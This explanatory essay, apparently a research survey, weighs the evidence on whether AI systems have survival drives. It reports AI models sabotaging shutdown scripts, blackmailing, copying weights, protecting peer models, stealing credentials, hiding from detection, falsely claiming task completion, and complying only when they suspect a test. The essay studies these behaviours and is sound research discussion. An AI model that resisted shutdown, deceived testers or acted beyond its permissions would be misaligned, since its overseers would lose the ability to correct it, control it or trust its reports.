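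A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked. A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* had described the same agents' stolen credentials and short-lived hiding places as functional self-preservation. Both descriptions can be accurate, since agents may avoid detection to keep working towards a score.

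#### Imitation of human text

Language models first learn to predict what people write, and people write a lot about wanting to live. If this is where resistance to shutdown comes from, training on more such text should increase it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a direct test, in which researchers fine-tuned models on answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving. In one such answer, the model is asked whether it is alive and says that it is not alive biologically, but that shutting it down would lose context and unfinished work.

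Another AI model then questioned the fine-tuned models in 36 situations involving shutdown, replacement or similar events, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10 for self-preserving words or actions. The models showed the same attitude in these new situations, most strongly after training on complete rewritten answers. In one conversation that scored 8, the model argued clearly for its own preservation but did not refuse or deceive anyone. The experiment shows that text can instil such behaviour without any population of competing models. Since developers don't normally train on answers like these, we can't infer from it how much of the behaviour in ordinary models comes from text.

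One of Palisade's results is better explained by imitation than by unfinished work. When researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after shutdown, the sabotage rate rose substantially in every model tested, although the maths problems were the same. DeepMind's warning about a wipe had no effect, but it came with an explicit order to put shutdown first. A learned association between deletion and death may therefore affect behaviour when instructions allow it.

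Models also protect other models. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang, 2026) describes recent findings in which models inflated another model's scores, tampered with shutdown mechanisms or copied its weights elsewhere to save it from shutdown, often without any stated incentive. Neither a drive for self-preservation nor a wish to finish one's own task predicts this behaviour. Imitation is a plausible source, since people in human writing often protect their companions, but the paper classifies the findings and does not include an experiment to distinguish between causes.

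#### Role-play prompted by the test

A model may also resist because it takes the situation for a story or puzzle in which it is supposed to resist. DeepMind found signs of this in Gemini. Of the runs in which Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, 33 per cent included reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. There were fewer failures after a warning, but 89 per cent of them included such reasoning. One of the DeepMind researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is how to take it without ending the game.

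Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it called the situation real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it called it an evaluation. These results seem to be evidence against the idea that the model blackmailed to please its testers, because in that case one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called evaluations.

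This doesn't quite rule out role-play, because a model that stays in character would also call the situation real. Asking the model to judge whether the situation was real may also have changed its behaviour. Opus 4 called the situation real in 21.4 per cent of the 500 runs and an evaluation in 64.8 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. Even if it had blackmailed in every run without a verdict, the overall blackmail rate would have been about 30 per cent, compared with 86 per cent or more when it wasn't asked. Thinking about the setting may have made the model more careful, or it may have stopped the model from playing along with the story.

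Tests built from real work reduce this problem but don't remove it. Judges found Biyani and colleagues' SWE-chat tests much harder to recognise as evaluations than tests built from benchmark tasks. Three of the seven models still failed to stop in some of the SWE-chat tests, while the other four always stopped. Models therefore sometimes resist without a dramatic script, but far less often than with one.

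Records of actual use suggest that AI systems rarely disobey users in harmful ways. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts and found 698 cases, about 0.4 per cent, in which AI systems acted against users' intentions or behaved deceptively. Resisting shutdown would account for only some of these cases.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews Anthropic's blackmail study and a 2024 experiment in which models sometimes reasoned about preserving their preferences and tried to copy their weights elsewhere. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as weak but positive, and finds that this evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. Neither study tested for subtler behaviour, such as concealing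 abilities or gathering resources well before any threat.

A promising design is the TBSP benchmark, described in *Existential Indifference*, in which a model decides whether to upgrade software, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. If the model invents drawbacks to switching in the first role and dismisses equal drawbacks in the second, it is favouring whichever system it takes itself to be. The model has no unfinished task that would explain this bias, though the bias could still come from human text.

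### Parameters and procedures instead of survivors

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes the best case that such results are not signs of an underlying drive. He argues that what exists depends on what a selection process acts on. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies before reproducing passes nothing on. Self-preservation therefore underlies everything else animals do.

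Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, to reduce its errors on tasks. Developers keep architectures that learn efficiently, procedures that reliably produce useful systems and data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of these stages rewards a system for having continued to exist. Even weights that perform poorly halfway through training contribute to the final result, because their errors determine the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing to later generations.

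Drexler also doubts that there is a stable individual for a survival drive to protect. A single AI product may call on dozens of models, each for a few seconds. Many copies can learn from their combined experience through shared updates, so knowledge outlasts any particular copy. He accepts the argument for instrumental self-preservation but stresses that it applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system that can reason about goals when asked does not necessarily have any. He adds in a footnote that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play.

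Drexler's argument that AI systems do not have survival drives by default accounts well for the models that accepted shutdown after finishing their work. He does not claim that AI systems never pursue goals or try to preserve themselves. He lists several ways they might come to do so, including reinforcement learning, human text in the training data and companies' pursuit of profit. He considers these risks contingent, meaning that they depend on design choices and that developers can therefore address them.

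He then argues that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that all highly capable AI will become dangerously autonomous. They have to prove it for every design, while he needs only one workable design that avoids the problem. This is a fair answer to a claim of inevitability, but it is less useful for predicting what companies will build, because the most profitable design may still be unsafe.

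Boudry, citing Drexler, thinks people use the word "goal" for two different things. Evolved creatures have non-negotiable goals that hold in every context and belong to a coherent self with a deep urge to preserve itself, while AI systems have narrow goals that depend on the context and involve no self. A language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. On this view, a model that pleads for its life only resembles something with a survival drive.

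The 2025 experiments support Boudry's point about context. Claude Opus 4 never interfered with the shutdown script in Palisade's maths test, but it resorted to blackmail in most of Anthropic's runs. A drive that operated in every context should have appeared in both. But Boudry's standard may be too strict even for animals. A worker bee that dies defending its hive does not show that bees never avoid danger. A model could likewise have a mild preference for staying on that instructions usually override, and DeepMind explicitly allowed for that possibility. For the models tested so far, the evidence excludes only a strong preference that operates in every context.

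His picture of a machine waiting for input also describes chatbots better than agents. Somebody has to start an agent, but it may then work for hours without further instructions, so shutting it down can interrupt a task.

### Whether a resemblance can do harm

An AI agent that exposes an executive's affair does the executive just as much harm if it was imitating a character in a thriller. Boudry concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying when models copy deceptive people. The cause of the behaviour still matters for prevention, because it determines which remedy will work and how far the behaviour will spread to new situations.

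A commenter on DeepMind's post argued that the difference has little bearing on the largest risks. They said a model that concludes in every session that staying on would help with its task will resist shutdown every time, even if nothing like a drive persists between sessions. A member of the DeepMind team replied that goals from instructions are much easier to control than goals a model carries everywhere. The team member added that if developers can tell the model in plain language that allowing shutdown always comes first, and it obeys, they have largely solved the problem.

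The experiments partly support that hope. Clear instructions reduced resistance in nearly every test, sometimes to zero. They had less effect in Anthropic's scenario, where a direct order not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Instructions also help only against behaviour that somebody has thought to forbid, and the same commenter doubted that developers could list every harmful action that might be useful.

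The no-evolution argument gives little assurance that a model will let people interrupt it during a task, which is when they mostly want to, often because it is doing the task badly. The argument does give a reason to expect that a model will not try to preserve itself when it is idle or has finished its task, and DeepMind's control supports this.

### Selection among motivations

Training can reward behaviour that happens to keep a model running, though Drexler is right that it does not reward a model for continuing to exist. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, treat a model's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, including motivations such as wanting a high score or wanting to follow instructions. In their framework, a motivation gains influence if it leads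 to behaviour that causes training to reinforce it and developers to deploy the model. A motivation inside a model can therefore spread without anything copying itself.

The arithmetic is the same as for competing models. Suppose that when something interrupts a training task, the model works round it in a fraction *p* of runs. Those runs get more reward because the model finishes the task, and each round of training multiplies the odds of working round an interruption by *r*. If *p* starts at 1 per cent and *r* is 1.1, then after 50 rounds the model works round interruptions in 54 per cent of runs, although nobody asked it to resist them. If developers then add shutdown requests to the training tasks and penalise the model for ignoring them, so that *r* becomes 0.9, the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent after another 50 rounds. These numbers are only illustrative, but the mechanism could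 explain why models that all lack ancestors differed so widely in Palisade's test.

Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish several kinds of motivation that would do well under such selection. A model might directly seek whatever gets it selected, such as reward. It might have an unrelated long-term aim and behave well in training because it expects deployment to serve that aim, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a mix of narrower motives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. Because developers' rewards are imperfect, the motives they intend may not be the ones selection favours most. For example, a model that falsely claims to have completed a task may score better than one that admits failure.

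This kind of selection cannot favour one motivation over another if both lead to the same behaviour. A model motivated to follow instructions and a model motivated to remain in use will both stop when a tester tells them to, as long as the second predicts that refusing would lead to retraining. The motivation that training produces may depend on what the model had already learned from human text, or on which motivation is easier to reach through training.

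Openly sabotaging a shutdown test is a poor strategy for a model that wants to stay deployed, because it draws attention that such a model should avoid. The crude resistance of o3 and Grok 4 therefore looks more like an excessive tendency to finish tasks than a calculated effort to survive. But perfect compliance is also weaker evidence against a wish to stay deployed than it seems, because a model with that wish might comply whenever it suspected a test. To tell whether a compliant model has such a wish, researchers would need evidence about what happens inside it, or tests that it cannot recognise.

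### One route among several

Animals acquired survival drives mainly through evolution among self-reproducing ancestors. For AI systems, evolution is one of several routes, and none of the behaviour in these experiments depended on it. Rewards for finishing tasks probably explain most of the resistance in Palisade's test and in the 2026 interruptions. Training on human text and the dramatic scenario seem to have contributed more to the blackmail, although no experiment has yet measured how much each contributed.

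The absence of a self-replicating population is therefore a weak reason to conclude that models have no survival drive, though the conclusion may be true of present models in the narrow sense. Nobody has shown that any of them values its own existence across tasks, and the clearest test found no resistance once the work was done. Ladish thinks this could change as companies train models on longer tasks. A model that is interrupted in many kinds of work might learn to protect itself in general, because one broad habit would replace the separate reason it had needed each time.
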